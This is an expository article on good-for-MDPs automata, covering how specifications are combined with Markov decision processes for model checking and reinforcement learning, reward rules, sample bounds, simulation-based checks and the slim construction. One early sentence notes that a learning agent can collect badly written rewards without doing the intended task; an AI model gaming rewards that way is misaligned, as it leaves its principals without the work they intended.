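# Ashutosh Trivedi's work on good-for-MDPs automata for probabilistic analysis and reinforcement learning

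## Why combining a specification with an unknown environment can go wrong

A good-for-MDPs automaton is a finite automaton that can stand in for a task specification when a program computes, or a learning agent discovers, the best way to act in an environment that involves chance. The usual mathematical model of such an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). Ernst Moritz Hahn, Mateo Perez, Sven Schewe, Fabio Somenzi, Ashutosh Trivedi (University of Colorado Boulder) and Dominik Wojtczak coined the term in *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (2019), presented at the TACAS conference in 2020. They extended the idea to a more general kind of automaton in *Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata*, presented at the ATVA conference in 2022.

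Reinforcement learning trains an agent through numerical rewards. Somebody has to write those rewards, and if they are badly written, the agent can collect them without doing the intended task. A logical formula states the task more exactly. To train on a formula, an engineer translates it into an automaton. The automaton moves in step with the environment as it reads the agent's run, and the agent receives rewards based on the automaton's moves. With the wrong automaton, however, a task that the agent could always complete looks partly or wholly impossible.

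### The parts and the product

A Markov decision process has finitely many states. In each state the agent picks an action, which leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) use a small grid as an example in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*. The action "north-east" moves the agent north with probability 0.4, moves it east with probability 0.4, and leaves it in place with probability 0.2. One cell is a trap that the agent can never leave. A strategy is a rule for picking actions, which may depend on the whole history. If every state offers only one action, the model is a Markov chain. In the learning setting, the agent does not know the probabilities and can only try actions and observe the results.

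Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes properties of infinite runs. G means "always" and F means "eventually", so GF p means that p holds infinitely often, and FG p means that p always holds from some point on. "The pendulum eventually stays upright" is written FG up. The task in the grid is to keep returning to two cells, s and g, written GF s ∧ GF g.

A Büchi automaton reads the labels of a run as a word, one letter at a time, and accepts if it takes some accepting transition infinitely often. Two states suffice for the grid task. In one state the automaton waits for s, in the other it waits for g, and the transition that completes a round is accepting. This automaton is deterministic because each state has exactly one transition for each letter. A nondeterministic automaton may have several transitions for the same letter, and it accepts a word if at least one choice of transitions leads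 to acceptance. Omega-regular objectives are the sets of infinite runs that finite automata of this kind can recognise, and every LTL formula defines one.

An end-component is a part of an MDP in which the agent can stay forever while visiting all of it infinitely often. The trap cell is an end-component by itself, and so is any group of cells among which the agent can keep circulating with actions that cannot make it slip out. Under any strategy, a run settles into some end-component with probability 1. Questions about the infinite future therefore reduce to how likely the agent is to reach an end-component in which it can succeed.

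The product runs the MDP and the automaton together. Its states are pairs (s, q) of an environment state and an automaton state. Its actions are pairs (a, q′), because the agent picks both an action and the automaton's next state. If the automaton allows q′ for the current letter, the product moves to (s′, q′) with the probability that the MDP moves from s to s′ under a. In the grid, the automaton state records which of the two cells the agent must visit next, which the agent needs to know and can't tell from its position. A learner can simulate the MDP and the automaton side by side, so it doesn't have to build the product in advance.

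One detail causes all the trouble below. The agent commits to q′ before chance has picked s′.

### Two probabilities that should agree

There are now two ways to measure the best achievable result for an MDP M and an automaton A:

- PSem (semantic) = the highest probability, over all strategies in M, that the run's labels form a word in the language of A.
- PSyn (syntactic) = the highest probability, over all strategies in the product, that the product takes accepting transitions infinitely often.

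PSem is what the user wants. PSyn is what an algorithm working on the product can compute or learn.

PSyn can never exceed PSem. Any strategy in the product can be used in M, with the automaton's state as memory. Whenever the product accepts, the agent has constructed an accepting run of A on the word it produced, so that word belongs to the language. PSem can exceed PSyn when the automaton is nondeterministic. A word belongs to the language if some accepting run exists, but finding that run may require knowing the whole infinite word, and the agent has to construct it letter by letter. A deterministic automaton leaves the agent no transitions to choose, so the two probabilities are equal.

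Hahn and colleagues turned the agreement into a definition: an automaton is good for MDPs (GFM) if PSyn equals PSem on every finite MDP.

*On Good-for-MDPs Automata* (Schewe, Tang and Zhanabekova, 2022) gives a small example of this failure. Its automaton accepts exactly two words: a forever, and one a followed by b forever. When it reads the first a, it must move either to a state that can accept only a's from then on or to one that can accept only b's. The environment is a Markov chain that starts in a state labelled a, then moves to one of two states and stays there forever. One of these is labelled a and the other b, and the chain moves to the likelier one with probability 2/3.

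Both outcomes satisfy the specification, so PSem is 1. In the product, however, the agent must choose the automaton's branch before the chain moves. It succeeds with probability 2/3 if it guesses the likelier letter and 1/3 if it guesses the other. Randomising only averages the two, so PSyn is 2/3. The agent cannot recover from a wrong guess, because the run then stays in an end-component with no accepting state.

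The loss can also lead an agent to choose a worse action. Suppose the first state had a second action that leads to "a forever" with probability 0.7 and otherwise to a violation. An agent trained on the product would prefer this action, because 0.7 is greater than 2/3, and would fail 30% of the time at a task it could have completed every time.

An automaton that has to guess repeatedly does worse. In the 2020 paper, Hahn and colleagues describe one that accepts every word over the letters a and b but must predict each letter before it arrives, and it gets stuck if a prediction is wrong. On a chain that produces a and b with probability 1/2 each, it survives n predictions with probability 1/2ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows. The chain therefore satisfies the property with probability 1 (PSem), but the product accepts with probability 0 (PSyn). This gap is due to the automaton, not the property.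 In the 2022 paper on alternating automata, Hahn and colleagues compare two automata for "infinitely many g's or infinitely many b's" on a chain that satisfies the property with probability 1. The product's acceptance probability is 0 with the nondeterministic automaton and 1 with the deterministic one.

The definition assumes that the environment's probabilities are unknown but fixed. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies models that give only a range for each probability and let an adversary pick values within it. GFM automata suffice for a restricted class of these models, called stable, but the general case needs good-for-games automata, whose choices work even against an adversary.

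### Why not simply use deterministic automata?

Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express every omega-regular objective. The standard counterexample is FG a, "from some point on only a". If a deterministic Büchi automaton recognised FG a, it would take an accepting transition after finitely many a's, because the word made up only of a's satisfies the objective. If it then read one b followed by a's forever, the word would still satisfy the objective, so the automaton would have to take another accepting transition after finitely many of those a's. Repeating this forever produces a word with infinitely many b's, which the automaton accepts even though it violates FG a.

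A nondeterministic automaton can fix this with one guess. It stays in a first state for as long as it likes, then jumps to a second state that allows only a's. The jump is harmless in an MDP because the agent can delay it until it has settled into an end-component where it can produce a's forever. Schewe and colleagues explain that chance is easier to handle than an adversary, because an adversary can exploit a single bad choice immediately and permanently. A run of an MDP eventually keeps returning to the same few states and choices, so the automaton gets more opportunities to choose well. The automaton with the 2/3 problem loses this advantage because it has to make its only guess on the first letter.

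The other option is to keep determinism and use a more complicated acceptance condition. A Rabin automaton has a list of pairs, each with a "red" and a "green" set, and accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits the red set only finitely often and the green set infinitely often. Deterministic Rabin automata can express every omega-regular objective, and model checkers had used them for years before Sadigh and colleagues applied them to reinforcement learning in 2014. Their method used one reward function per pair, with a penalty for red states and a positive reward for green states.

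*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) gives a four-cell example in which rewarding an agent according to a single Rabin pair fails. The agent starts in a corner and must eventually stay forever in either of the two neighbouring cells, without ever entering the fourth. The action "rest" keeps it in place, and "go" moves it along the row with probability p and along the column with probability 1−p. Going once and then resting succeeds with probability 1. But each Rabin pair rewards only one of the two good cells, so an agent that follows one pair's rewards and lands in the other good cell will leave it and risk entering the forbidden cell. Its chance of success drops to 1/(2−p) for one pair and 1/(1+p) for the other, which are both 2/3 when p = 1/2.

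A second difficulty arises even with a single pair. Rewards for accepting transitions measure how often those transitions occur, but the specification requires only that they occur infinitely often. Suppose each accepting transition earns a reward of 1. A strategy that always accepts at every tenth step earns an average of 0.1 per step. Another strategy has a 0.5 probability of accepting at every step and a 0.5 probability of never accepting. It earns an expected average of 0.5, even though it is worse because it satisfies the specification only half the time.

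In *An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2022) proved that no reward scheme can make Rabin automata work for reinforcement learning if two conditions hold. The first is that rewards depend only on the automaton's transitions and on tunable parameters, with no further memory. The second is that the learner's objective is convex, meaning that a mixture of optimal memoryless strategies is also optimal. Discounted and average reward are both convex in this sense.

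Suppose an agent writes a or b at every step, and the specification is "eventually only a's, or eventually only b's". A two-state deterministic automaton that remembers the last letter recognises this with a Rabin condition. "Always a" and "always b" both satisfy the specification with certainty, so a faithful reward scheme must make both optimal. By convexity, choosing each letter by a coin flip is then optimal too. But with probability 1 this strategy writes both letters infinitely often, which violates the specification. Hahn and colleagues showed that, in general, a faithful translation requires both the accepting and the rejecting sets of recurring states to be closed under union. Büchi and parity conditions meet this requirement, but Rabin conditions and their duals, Streett conditions, do not.

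The theorem does not rule out translations that add memory. One can convert a Rabin automaton into a parity automaton, though the number of states may grow factorially. For average rewards, *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) gives a faithful translation using reward machines, which are finite-state devices that assign rewards according to their own state. GFM Büchi automata do not need this added memory. They can express every omega-regular objective, and their acceptance condition is simple enough to turn into a reward.

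### The ζ rule

The reward comes from the same paper that exposed the Rabin problem. It uses a number ζ (zeta) strictly between 0 and 1. Each time the product takes an accepting transition, with probability 1−ζ the episode ends and the agent receives reward 1. Otherwise, the run continues. There is no other reward and no discounting, so the agent's expected return is the probability that the episode ever ends.

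With ζ = 0.99, a run that takes exactly ten accepting transitions earns 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.096, on average, while a run that takes infinitely many earns 1. The number of steps between accepting transitions doesn't affect these values, which removes the second of the two difficulties above.

Hahn and colleagues showed that a memoryless strategy's return lies between a and a + (1−ζ)·f, where a is the probability that the strategy makes the product accept and f is the expected number of accepting transitions taken before the run reaches the states it will keep revisiting forever. The return can therefore exceed the acceptance probability only because of accepting transitions taken along the way. A finite product has finitely many memoryless strategies, so there is a positive gap δ between the best and second-best acceptance probabilities, and f has a largest value f_max. If (1−ζ)·f_max <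 δ, a strategy with less than the best acceptance probability cannot have the highest return. This proves the limit theorem, which states that for every ζ above some threshold below 1, any strategy that maximises the return also maximises the probability of satisfying the specification. If some strategy satisfies the specification with probability 1, this holds for every ζ.

The weakness is that δ and f_max depend on the transition probabilities, which the learner does not know. Suppose one strategy takes ten accepting transitions and then fails for certain, while another takes none on the way and succeeds with probability 0.05. At ζ = 0.99, the first earns 0.096 and can beat the second. The theorem requires ζ above 0.995 here, but one must already know the MDP to calculate that bound. *Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* makes the same objection to parameterised reductions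 in general, that they are correct for some value of the parameter but do not specify how to compute it.

Setting ζ extremely close to 1 is a remedy with a drawback, because the reward becomes rare. At ζ = 0.9999, it arrives on average after 10,000 accepting transitions. In an experiment in the 2018 paper, the choice of ζ affected learning although in theory any value would work there. The agent chose between a chain of states that had many accepting transitions but did not lead to success and a chain that had none but did. After 20,000 episodes of 80 steps at low ζ, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, assigned the two chains equal values, and the resulting mixed strategy succeeded half the time. As ζ rose, the probability of success jumped to 1, but the estimate for the bad chain fell to its true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

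### How many samples are enough?

An engineer might settle for a strategy that is within ε of the optimum with probability at least 1−δ, where δ is the permitted failure rate, after a number of samples fixed in advance. This is called a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that such a guarantee exists for an LTL formula only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether the formula holds. This condition allows "a holds for two steps" but rules out "eventually reach the goal" and any formula that needs GF or FG.

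Their proof uses two MDPs that look the same until a rare event happens. In each, one action leads to the goal with probability p and the other leads to a dead end with probability p; otherwise nothing changes. The MDPs differ only in which action does which. Until the agent has seen one of these moves, it can only guess, so any learner needs at least log(2δ)/log(1−p) samples. For δ = 0.1, that is about 160 when p is 0.01 and about 1.6 million when p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of samples is enough for every MDP. Yang and colleagues also ran existing algorithms, including the ζ rule, and found that the number of samples needed for a good strategy rose steeply as p fell.

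Two years later, Perez and colleagues gave a guarantee that depends on one more property of the environment, the ε-recurrence time T. This is the number of steps within which, with probability at least 1−ε, a run has entered the region where it will stay forever and visited every state there at least twice. T is measured for the slowest memoryless strategy. Their algorithm, ω-PAC, estimates the transition probabilities instead of using the ζ rule. To encourage exploration, it treats every action tried fewer than k times as if it led straight to success. It stops once its current strategy cannot reach any such action within T steps. The resulting strategy is within 6ε of optimal with probability at least 1−δ. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of steps spent on strategies more than 9ε below optimal grows as |S|³|A|T³/ε⁴, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The guarantee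 applies to the product, so it carries over to the original MDP only if the automaton is GFM.

This does not contradict the impossibility proof, because T grows as p shrinks. The user still has to supply T. Knowing the smallest transition probability gives an upper bound on T, but a very loose one. For the grid example, whose product has 12 states and a T of 19, the formula gives more than 20 billion steps if one takes 0.2 as the smallest probability. The choice of k is also conservative. With ε = 1/20 and δ = 1/10, it requires roughly 71 million trials of each action in each state. The program took about 40 minutes. In Perez and colleagues' experiments it always returned an optimal strategy, so they suspected that far fewer trials would be enough.

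A user who knows neither T nor the smallest transition probability cannot get a bound on how long learning will take. The 2024 paper on average rewards proved that a learner can still reach optimal strategies for all omega-regular objectives in the limit, by solving a sequence of discounted problems. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger form of convergence for the task of reaching a target, to which the product construction reduces the others. In stage k, the algorithm assumes that the smallest transition probability is 1/2ᵏ and sets its error tolerance and failure rate to the same value. Eventually the assumed probability is low enough and the tolerance is smaller than the gap between the best strategy and the next best. With probability 1, every strategy after some finite stage is then exactly optimal. That stage depends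 on the smallest probability and on the gap, so a user cannot tell from the guarantee whether it has passed.

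## Checking whether an automaton is safe to use with every MDP

The definition of a GFM automaton covers every finite MDP, and there are infinitely many. Testing an automaton on a few of them therefore cannot prove that it is GFM, though it may show that it isn't. An engineer who takes an automaton from a general-purpose translator needs some other argument that it is safe.

### Classes that were already known

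In 2020, Hahn and colleagues listed three classes of automata known to be GFM. Deterministic automata are trivially GFM because they leave the agent nothing to choose.

Good-for-games automata are the second class. They are defined by a game in which one player, Adam, names letters one at a time and the other, Eve, moves a token along a matching transition. Eve must be able to produce an accepting run whenever Adam's infinite word belongs to the language. Abu Radi, Kupferman and Leshkowitz (2023), in *A Hierarchy of Nondeterminism*, point out that such an automaton is always GFM. The agent can follow its best strategy in the MDP and make the automaton's choices as Eve would, without lowering its probability of satisfying the objective.

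The third class consists of limit-deterministic Büchi automata that meet some side conditions. A limit-deterministic automaton makes no nondeterministic choices after taking an accepting transition. The side conditions are needed because the automaton from the 2/3 example in the previous section is also limit-deterministic. The usual constructions avoid its early, binding guess by tracking all the states a run could have reached, and they let the agent jump into the deterministic part at any step.

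The automaton for FG a from the previous section is safe to use with every MDP but not against an adversary, because Adam can react to the jump. He writes a's until Eve jumps, then one b, then a's forever. His word satisfies FG a, but her run is stuck. If she never jumps, his word is all a's and her run never accepts. Random outcomes in an MDP can't react this way, because their probabilities do not depend on the automaton's state.

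### The simulation game

To get beyond the three classes, Hahn and colleagues used simulation, an established way of comparing two automata. Let A be the candidate and B a reference automaton that recognises the same language and is known to be GFM. Two players each move a pebble, the spoiler on B and the duplicator on A:

1. The spoiler puts her pebble on B's initial state, and the duplicator puts his on A's.
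2. The spoiler picks a letter and moves her pebble along a transition of B for that letter.
3. The duplicator moves his pebble along a transition of A for the same letter.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 forever.

The duplicator wins if his run is accepting or the spoiler's run is rejecting. A simulates B if the duplicator has a winning strategy.

By the key lemma, A is GFM if it simulates a GFM automaton B that recognises the same language. Because B is GFM, every finite MDP has a strategy in its product with B that accepts with probability PSem. An agent in the product with A can copy that strategy by tracking an imaginary run of B, treating each move in that run as the spoiler's, and answering in A with the duplicator's winning strategy. The agent doesn't need to know future moves, because the duplicator's strategy uses only moves the spoiler has already made. Whenever the imaginary run of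 B accepts, the real run of A accepts too, so PSyn for A is at least PSem. PSyn can never be greater than PSem, so the two are equal.

The lemma also implies that a GFM automaton stays GFM when it is shrunk by merging states so that the smaller automaton simulates the original. Many tools do this, for example with algorithms based on "direct" or "delayed" simulation. Preserving only the language would not be enough, because the automaton in the previous section that has to predict every letter recognises the same language as a one-state deterministic automaton but is not GFM.

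A program can decide who wins by solving a parity game. Each position records where the two pebbles are and, on the duplicator's turn, which letter he has to match. A move gets the number 2 if the duplicator takes an accepting transition, 1 if the spoiler does, and 0 otherwise. The duplicator wins if the largest number that keeps recurring is even. He loses only when that number is 1, which means the spoiler's run accepts and his own does not. Hahn and colleagues found that constructing this game always took much longer than solving it.

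### Letting the duplicator know what will recur

Ordinary simulation treats the spoiler as an adversary, so some automata fail it even though they are safe to use with MDPs, where the outcomes of actions are random. Hahn and colleagues give an example for the property GF a ∨ GF b, "infinitely many a's or infinitely many b's", over the letters a, b and c. The reference B is deterministic. The candidate A starts in a waiting state and has to move to one of two parts, where it then stays. One part accepts if a occurs infinitely often, and the other accepts if b does.

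The spoiler wins the ordinary game by writing a's until the duplicator leaves the waiting state. If he has moved to the part for a, she writes only b's from then on, and otherwise only a's. B accepts the resulting word, but the duplicator's run in A is not accepting. He also loses if he waits forever, since A never accepts in the waiting state. A is still GFM, because in an MDP the agent can wait until the run has settled in an end-component, see which letter recurs there, and then move.

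Accepting end-component (AEC) simulation gives the duplicator this information. An accepting end-component is an end-component of the product that contains an accepting transition. At some point in the game the spoiler must announce that she has reached one and declare what will recur in it. In the most informative version, she lists every sequence of ℓ transitions of B that can still occur, for some fixed length ℓ, and promises that all of them will occur infinitely often. The duplicator now has four ways to win:

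- his run accepts;
- her run rejects;
- she never makes an announcement;
- her run does not comply with the announcement she made.

These rules favour the duplicator, but a win for the duplicator still proves that A is GFM. The product of the MDP and B has an optimal strategy that needs neither memory nor randomness, and fixing this strategy turns the product into a Markov chain. With probability 1, a run of the chain enters a part that it never leaves, where every possible finite sequence of transitions occurs infinitely often. An agent that knows the chain can therefore make a truthful announcement on the spoiler's behalf as soon as its imaginary run of B enters an accepting part. Runs that contradict the announcement have probability 0, so the duplicator's extra ways of winning do not reduce the agent's chance of an accepting run in A. The rest of the proof is the same as for ordinary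 simulation.

The full list of sequences can be very long, so Hahn and colleagues implemented two versions that need less computation. In the first, the spoiler makes her announcement as she takes an accepting transition, and promises only that she will take that transition infinitely often. In the second, the duplicator may later replace the recorded transition with another accepting transition that the spoiler has just taken.

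The first version is not enough for GF a ∨ GF b, because the spoiler can announce an accepting transition of B that reads c. The duplicator then knows that c will recur but learns nothing about a or b. If he may update, he waits for the next accepting transition that reads a or b, records it, and moves to the matching part of A. If the spoiler keeps taking this transition, its letter recurs and A accepts. If she stops, she breaks her promise and loses.

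### How often the check succeeds

General-purpose translators often produce small automata, but they do not aim to make them GFM. Hahn and colleagues tested how often the automata are GFM anyway. They used SPOT, a software library for temporal logic and automata, to generate 1,000 random LTL formulas with four propositions and a tree size of 50, which controls formula length. SPOT's translator, ltl2tgba, turned each formula into a Büchi automaton. The researchers' own program then built a limit-deterministic automaton from it and checked whether the Büchi automaton simulated the limit-deterministic one, with a timeout of ten minutes.

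| Outcome | Number of formulas |
|---|---|
| Automaton already deterministic | 315 |
| GFM by ordinary simulation | 103 |
| GFM by AEC simulation, without updates | 11 |
| GFM by AEC simulation, with updates | 1 |
| No simulation | 501 |
| Timeout | 69 |

Hahn and colleagues say in their introduction that the GFM property is "quite frequent" for automata built from random formulas. That is a fair description, since 430 of 1,000 automata were found to be GFM, but 315 of these were deterministic and needed no check. The method showed that 115 of the 685 nondeterministic automata, or about 17%, were GFM, and the AEC variants contributed only 12 of those.

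The true share of GFM automata could be much higher, because an automaton that fails a simulation test may still be safe. Failure shows only that the automaton cannot match one reference under one set of rules. For example, the automaton for GF a ∨ GF b is GFM, but it fails both ordinary simulation and AEC simulation without updates. The experiment therefore does not estimate how many of the 501 would be safe to use.

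For the 115 settled cases, SPOT's automata had 15.21 states on average, compared with 46.35 for those from ltl2ldba, a program in the Owl library that builds limit-deterministic automata directly from formulas. The one automaton that needed updates had 24 states, while Owl's had 41. SPOT's automata had no such advantage over Owl's semi-deterministic automata. Hahn and colleagues divided SPOT's size by Owl's for each formula, and the mean ratio was 1.0335, so SPOT's automata were slightly larger on average. They were smaller in about 24% of cases, and many pairs were the same size. Running the check gives an engineer the option of using the smaller of the two automata for each formula.

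### An exact test

Schewe and colleagues gave the first procedure that always decides whether a Büchi automaton is GFM. It runs in exponential time (EXPTIME). If the automaton is not GFM, the procedure also produces a counterexample, a Markov chain that satisfies the specification with probability 1 but whose product with the automaton accepts with a lower probability.

The procedure only has to consider finite Markov chains, which are MDPs with no choice of action. Fixing an optimal finite-memory strategy in a finite MDP leaves a finite Markov chain. So if using the automaton preserves the probability of satisfying the objective on every finite Markov chain, it also preserves the maximum probability on every finite MDP.

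It also needs to consider only chains that satisfy the specification with probability 1. This is more surprising, since an automaton might conceivably pass on all of these and still lose something on a chain that satisfies the specification with probability 0.6. Schewe and colleagues ruled this out by looking at the two ways in which a choice can do lasting damage:

- The transition loses words, meaning that some continuation was still acceptable before the choice and no longer is.
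- The automaton enters a state from which it would fail on some chain that satisfies the rest of the specification with probability 1.

Suppose first that the agent can always avoid both kinds of damage by looking only at the letters so far. On any chain, it does so until the run settles into its final component. From there, the rest of the run satisfies the specification with probability either 1 or 0. If it is 1, the automaton is in a state from which it can also accept with probability 1. The agent therefore achieves the chain's full probability of satisfying the specification, whether that is 0.6 or 1.

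Now suppose that the agent cannot always avoid the damage. Schewe and colleagues construct a chain that writes random letters and at every step may branch into a continuation that the automaton can no longer accept if an earlier choice did damage. They exclude beginnings that no accepted word has and give every state an exit that completes an accepted word, so the chain satisfies the specification with probability 1. But however the agent chooses, there is a positive probability that the chain branches into a continuation the automaton can no longer accept, so PSyn is below 1. Any automaton that is not GFM therefore fails on some chain of this kind. In the 2/3 example, one transition for the first a loses the word "a forever" and the other loses "a, then b forever".

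Restricting the test to probability 1 helps because the result then depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their exact probabilities. A chain can be unfolded into an infinite tree of possible futures, which a tree automaton can read. The procedure first builds a GFM automaton G for the candidate's language. It then builds one tree automaton that accepts the trees on which G succeeds with probability 1, and another that accepts the trees on which the candidate does not. The candidate is GFM exactly when no tree is accepted by both. Any tree that both accept yields a counterexample.

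Doing this directly would take doubly exponential time, because a tree can have as many branches at each point as the chain has states. Schewe and colleagues showed that a candidate with n states needs at most n+1 branches at each point, one for each of its states and one for G. The running time is then polynomial in n!, or in the size of the alphabet if that is larger. For n = 15, roughly the average size of SPOT's automata in the 115 settled cases, n! is about 1.3 trillion. This is a worst-case bound, but it suggests trying simulation first.

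There is probably no fast method for all cases, since the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Schewe and colleagues proved this by reduction from a problem already known to be PSPACE-hard, deciding whether a nondeterministic automaton N on finite words accepts every word. From N they construct a Büchi automaton that reads blocks of letters separated by a marker, $. On the first letter, it must choose one of two branches. The first branch accepts if N accepts infinitely many of the blocks. The second accepts regardless of what the blocks contain, provided the second letter of the input is $.

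If N accepts every word, the first branch is always a correct choice and the automaton is GFM. If N rejects some word w, consider a chain whose second letter is $ with probability 1/2. After that, it repeats one block forever, either w or a word that N accepts, each with probability 1/2. The specification fails only if the second letter is not $ and the block is w, so PSem is 3/4. Each branch succeeds with probability 1/2, so PSyn is 1/2 and the automaton is not GFM. Deciding whether the automaton is GFM therefore decides whether N accepts every word.

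An engineer needs to check each automaton only once, and a positive answer makes later work faster. For the stable models mentioned in the previous section, *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* reports that probability-1 analysis takes time exponential in the size of an arbitrary Büchi automaton but polynomial in the size of a GFM one.

### Random choices and other sufficient conditions

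An agent could also make the automaton's choices at random. *Resolving Nondeterminism with Randomness* (Henzinger, Prakash and Thejaswini, 2025) studies automata for which this works. In the setting closest to MDPs, an opponent fixes the whole word before revealing it letter by letter. The automaton is "stochastically resolvable" if some random rule, possibly with memory, produces an accepting run with probability 1 on every word in the language. One example in the paper accepts every word over a and b, but a run reaches the final state only after correctly predicting the next letter. The run can try again after a wrong prediction, so guessing at random eventually succeeds. An adversary who saw each guess before choosing the letter could make every guess wrong, so the automaton is not good for games.

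However, it is GFM, as is every stochastically resolvable automaton. The agent can follow its best strategy in the MDP, choosing actions without regard to the automaton, while separate coin tosses choose the automaton's transitions. The tosses don't affect the word, so we can treat it as fixed in advance. If the word is in the language, the run accepts with probability 1. Weinhuber, De Giacomo and colleagues proved a version of this for automata whose coin tosses need no memory in *Good-for-MDP State Reduction for Stochastic LTL Planning* (2025).

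The converse is false, as the automaton for FG a shows. On the word made up only of a's, a random rule must jump eventually, so after some number N of a's it has jumped with probability greater than 1/2. If a b follows those N letters and the rest of the word is all a's, the word still satisfies FG a, but the run fails more than half the time. An agent in an MDP can do better because it can base the jump on the state of the environment. *Resolving Nondeterminism by Chance* (Paul, Purser and colleagues, 2025) requires only that the random rule succeed with at least some probability λ, and proves that no algorithm can check this for all nondeterministic automata on finite words.

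Abu Radi and colleagues relate GFM to semantic determinism, which means that all transitions from a state on the same letter lead to states with the same language, so no choice loses any words. For Büchi automata this implies GFM, and the proof again uses random choices. Suppose the word belongs to the language, but the run settles into a part of the product without accepting states. Since no choice has lost any words, some finite series of choices still leads to an accepting state. Random choices follow that series with positive probability, so the accepting state belongs to the same part, which is a contradiction. The implication fails for co-Büchi automata, because they accept only if the run avoids certain states from some point on, and occasional good choices don't guarantee that.

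They also proved that every GFM automaton can be made deterministic by deleting transitions, losing only a set of words that has probability 0 when each letter is drawn uniformly at random. This necessary condition is weak. Random letters satisfy FG a with probability 0, so even an automaton that accepts nothing would meet it for that property.

The sufficient conditions differ in how hard they are to check for a Büchi automaton:

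| Property | Implies GFM? | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Good for games | Yes | Polynomial time |
| Semantically deterministic | Yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Stochastically resolvable | Yes | Open |
| GFM | | PSPACE-hard, in EXPTIME |

The polynomial-time test is seriously limited because Büchi automata that are good for games or semantically deterministic recognise only languages that deterministic Büchi automata can also recognise, as Abu Radi and colleagues explain. This excludes FG a, for example. Hahn and colleagues describe their 685 remaining formulas as not expressible by deterministic Büchi automata, so none of the automata for those formulas could have passed either test. For such specifications, the engineer has to use simulation or the exact procedure, or build an automaton that is GFM by construction.

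## Building an automaton that is small and easy to learn with

An engineer can avoid the check by constructing an automaton that is certain to be GFM. In the 2020 paper, Hahn and colleagues showed how to turn any Büchi automaton into an equivalent GFM one with at most two successors for each state and letter. They called these automata "slim".

### The slim construction

A state of the slim automaton is a pair (S, S′) of sets of states of the original automaton. S contains the states the original could be in now, except any the agent has chosen to drop. S′ contains the members of S that the original could have reached through an accepting transition since the last reset. At the start, S contains the initial state and S′ is empty.

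Each new letter determines two sets. R holds all successors of S. R′ holds the successors of S′, plus any states that accepting transitions reach from S. The agent then has up to two options:

- **Continue:** the automaton moves to (R, R′). If R′ has caught up with R, it resets to (R, ∅) instead, and this transition is accepting.
- **Promote:** if R′ is not empty, the agent may move to (R′, ∅) and drop every other state. This transition is always accepting.

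If R is empty, the run is stuck.

Take the two-state automaton for FG a from the first section, with q0 as the state where it waits and q1 as the state that allows only a's. It can jump from q0 to q1 on any a, and only the loop on q1 is accepting. The construction gives four states:

| State | Continue on a | Promote on a | On b |
|---|---|---|---|
| ({q0}, ∅) | ({q0, q1}, ∅) | not available | ({q0}, ∅) |
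| ({q0, q1}, ∅) | ({q0, q1}, {q1}) | ({q1}, ∅) | ({q0}, ∅) |
| ({q0, q1}, {q1}) | ({q0, q1}, {q1}) | ({q1}, ∅) | ({q0}, ∅) |
| ({q1}, ∅) | ({q1}, ∅), accepting | same as continuing | stuck |

The first *a* adds q1 to S through a non-accepting transition, so S′ stays empty. The agent can jump to ({q1}, ∅) only on a second consecutive *a*, which uses the accepting loop. In the original automaton, the agent could already jump on the first *a*.

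The slim automaton accepts only words that the original accepts. After each accepting transition, the new S contains only states that the original could have reached through an accepting transition since the previous reset. If resets keep happening, the original therefore has finite runs with more and more accepting transitions. It then has an infinite accepting run by Kőnig's lemma, which says that an infinite tree with finite branching has an infinite branch.

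Hahn and colleagues proved that the slim automaton is GFM by showing that it simulates an older limit-deterministic automaton already known to be GFM. In the older automaton, the agent can jump to any nonempty subset of the reachable states, and the automaton then follows the "continue" rule. In the simulation game, the duplicator keeps his first set at least as large as the spoiler's and promotes whenever he can without losing any of her states. If he takes no accepting transition between two of hers, then by the later one his second set contains every state in her second set, which has caught up with her first. He can therefore promote safely at that point, so if she takes infinitely many accepting transitions, he does too.

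The slim automaton offers fewer options than the older construction. If the original automaton could be in any of ten states, the older construction allows 1,023 possible jumps, one for each nonempty subset, while the slim automaton allows a single promotion. Having fewer options helps a learning agent, which has to find the right one by trial and error. It matters little to a model checker, which is given the MDP and can work backwards from the end-components where the agent succeeds.

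### How small a GFM automaton can be

Each of the n original states is either outside S, in S only, or in both sets, so the slim automaton has at most 3ⁿ states. Because S′ is always strictly smaller than S, the exact maximum is 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ. For FG a, the maximum is five states, of which the automaton can reach four.

Some exponential growth is unavoidable. Schewe and Tang (*On the Succinctness of Good-for-MDPs Automata*, 2023) proved exponential gaps between GFM automata and both more and less restricted kinds of automata. The current version of the paper by Schewe and colleagues includes these results, with a better bound for deterministic automata.

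The first gap concerns the language of words over 0, 1 and $ in which the letter n places before the first $ is a 1. A nondeterministic automaton with n+2 states recognises this language by guessing which 1 is n places before the first $. Any GFM automaton for it needs at least 2ⁿ states. For n = 20, the nondeterministic automaton has 22 states, while a GFM automaton needs more than a million.

The proof uses 2ⁿ Markov chains. Each writes a different sequence of n bits and then continues with the same random process, which writes $ with probability 1/2 and otherwise 0 or 1 with equal probability. For n = 2, the probability of satisfying the specification is 1/8 after 00, 3/8 after 01, 5/8 after 10 and 7/8 after 11. If a GFM automaton were in the same state after two of these sequences, the product would have the same acceptance probability after both, because the chains continue identically.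 The satisfaction probabilities differ, so the automaton needs a separate state for each sequence. The small automaton in this example never has more than one run on a word, so even an automaton with that strong restriction can require many more states when converted to a GFM automaton.

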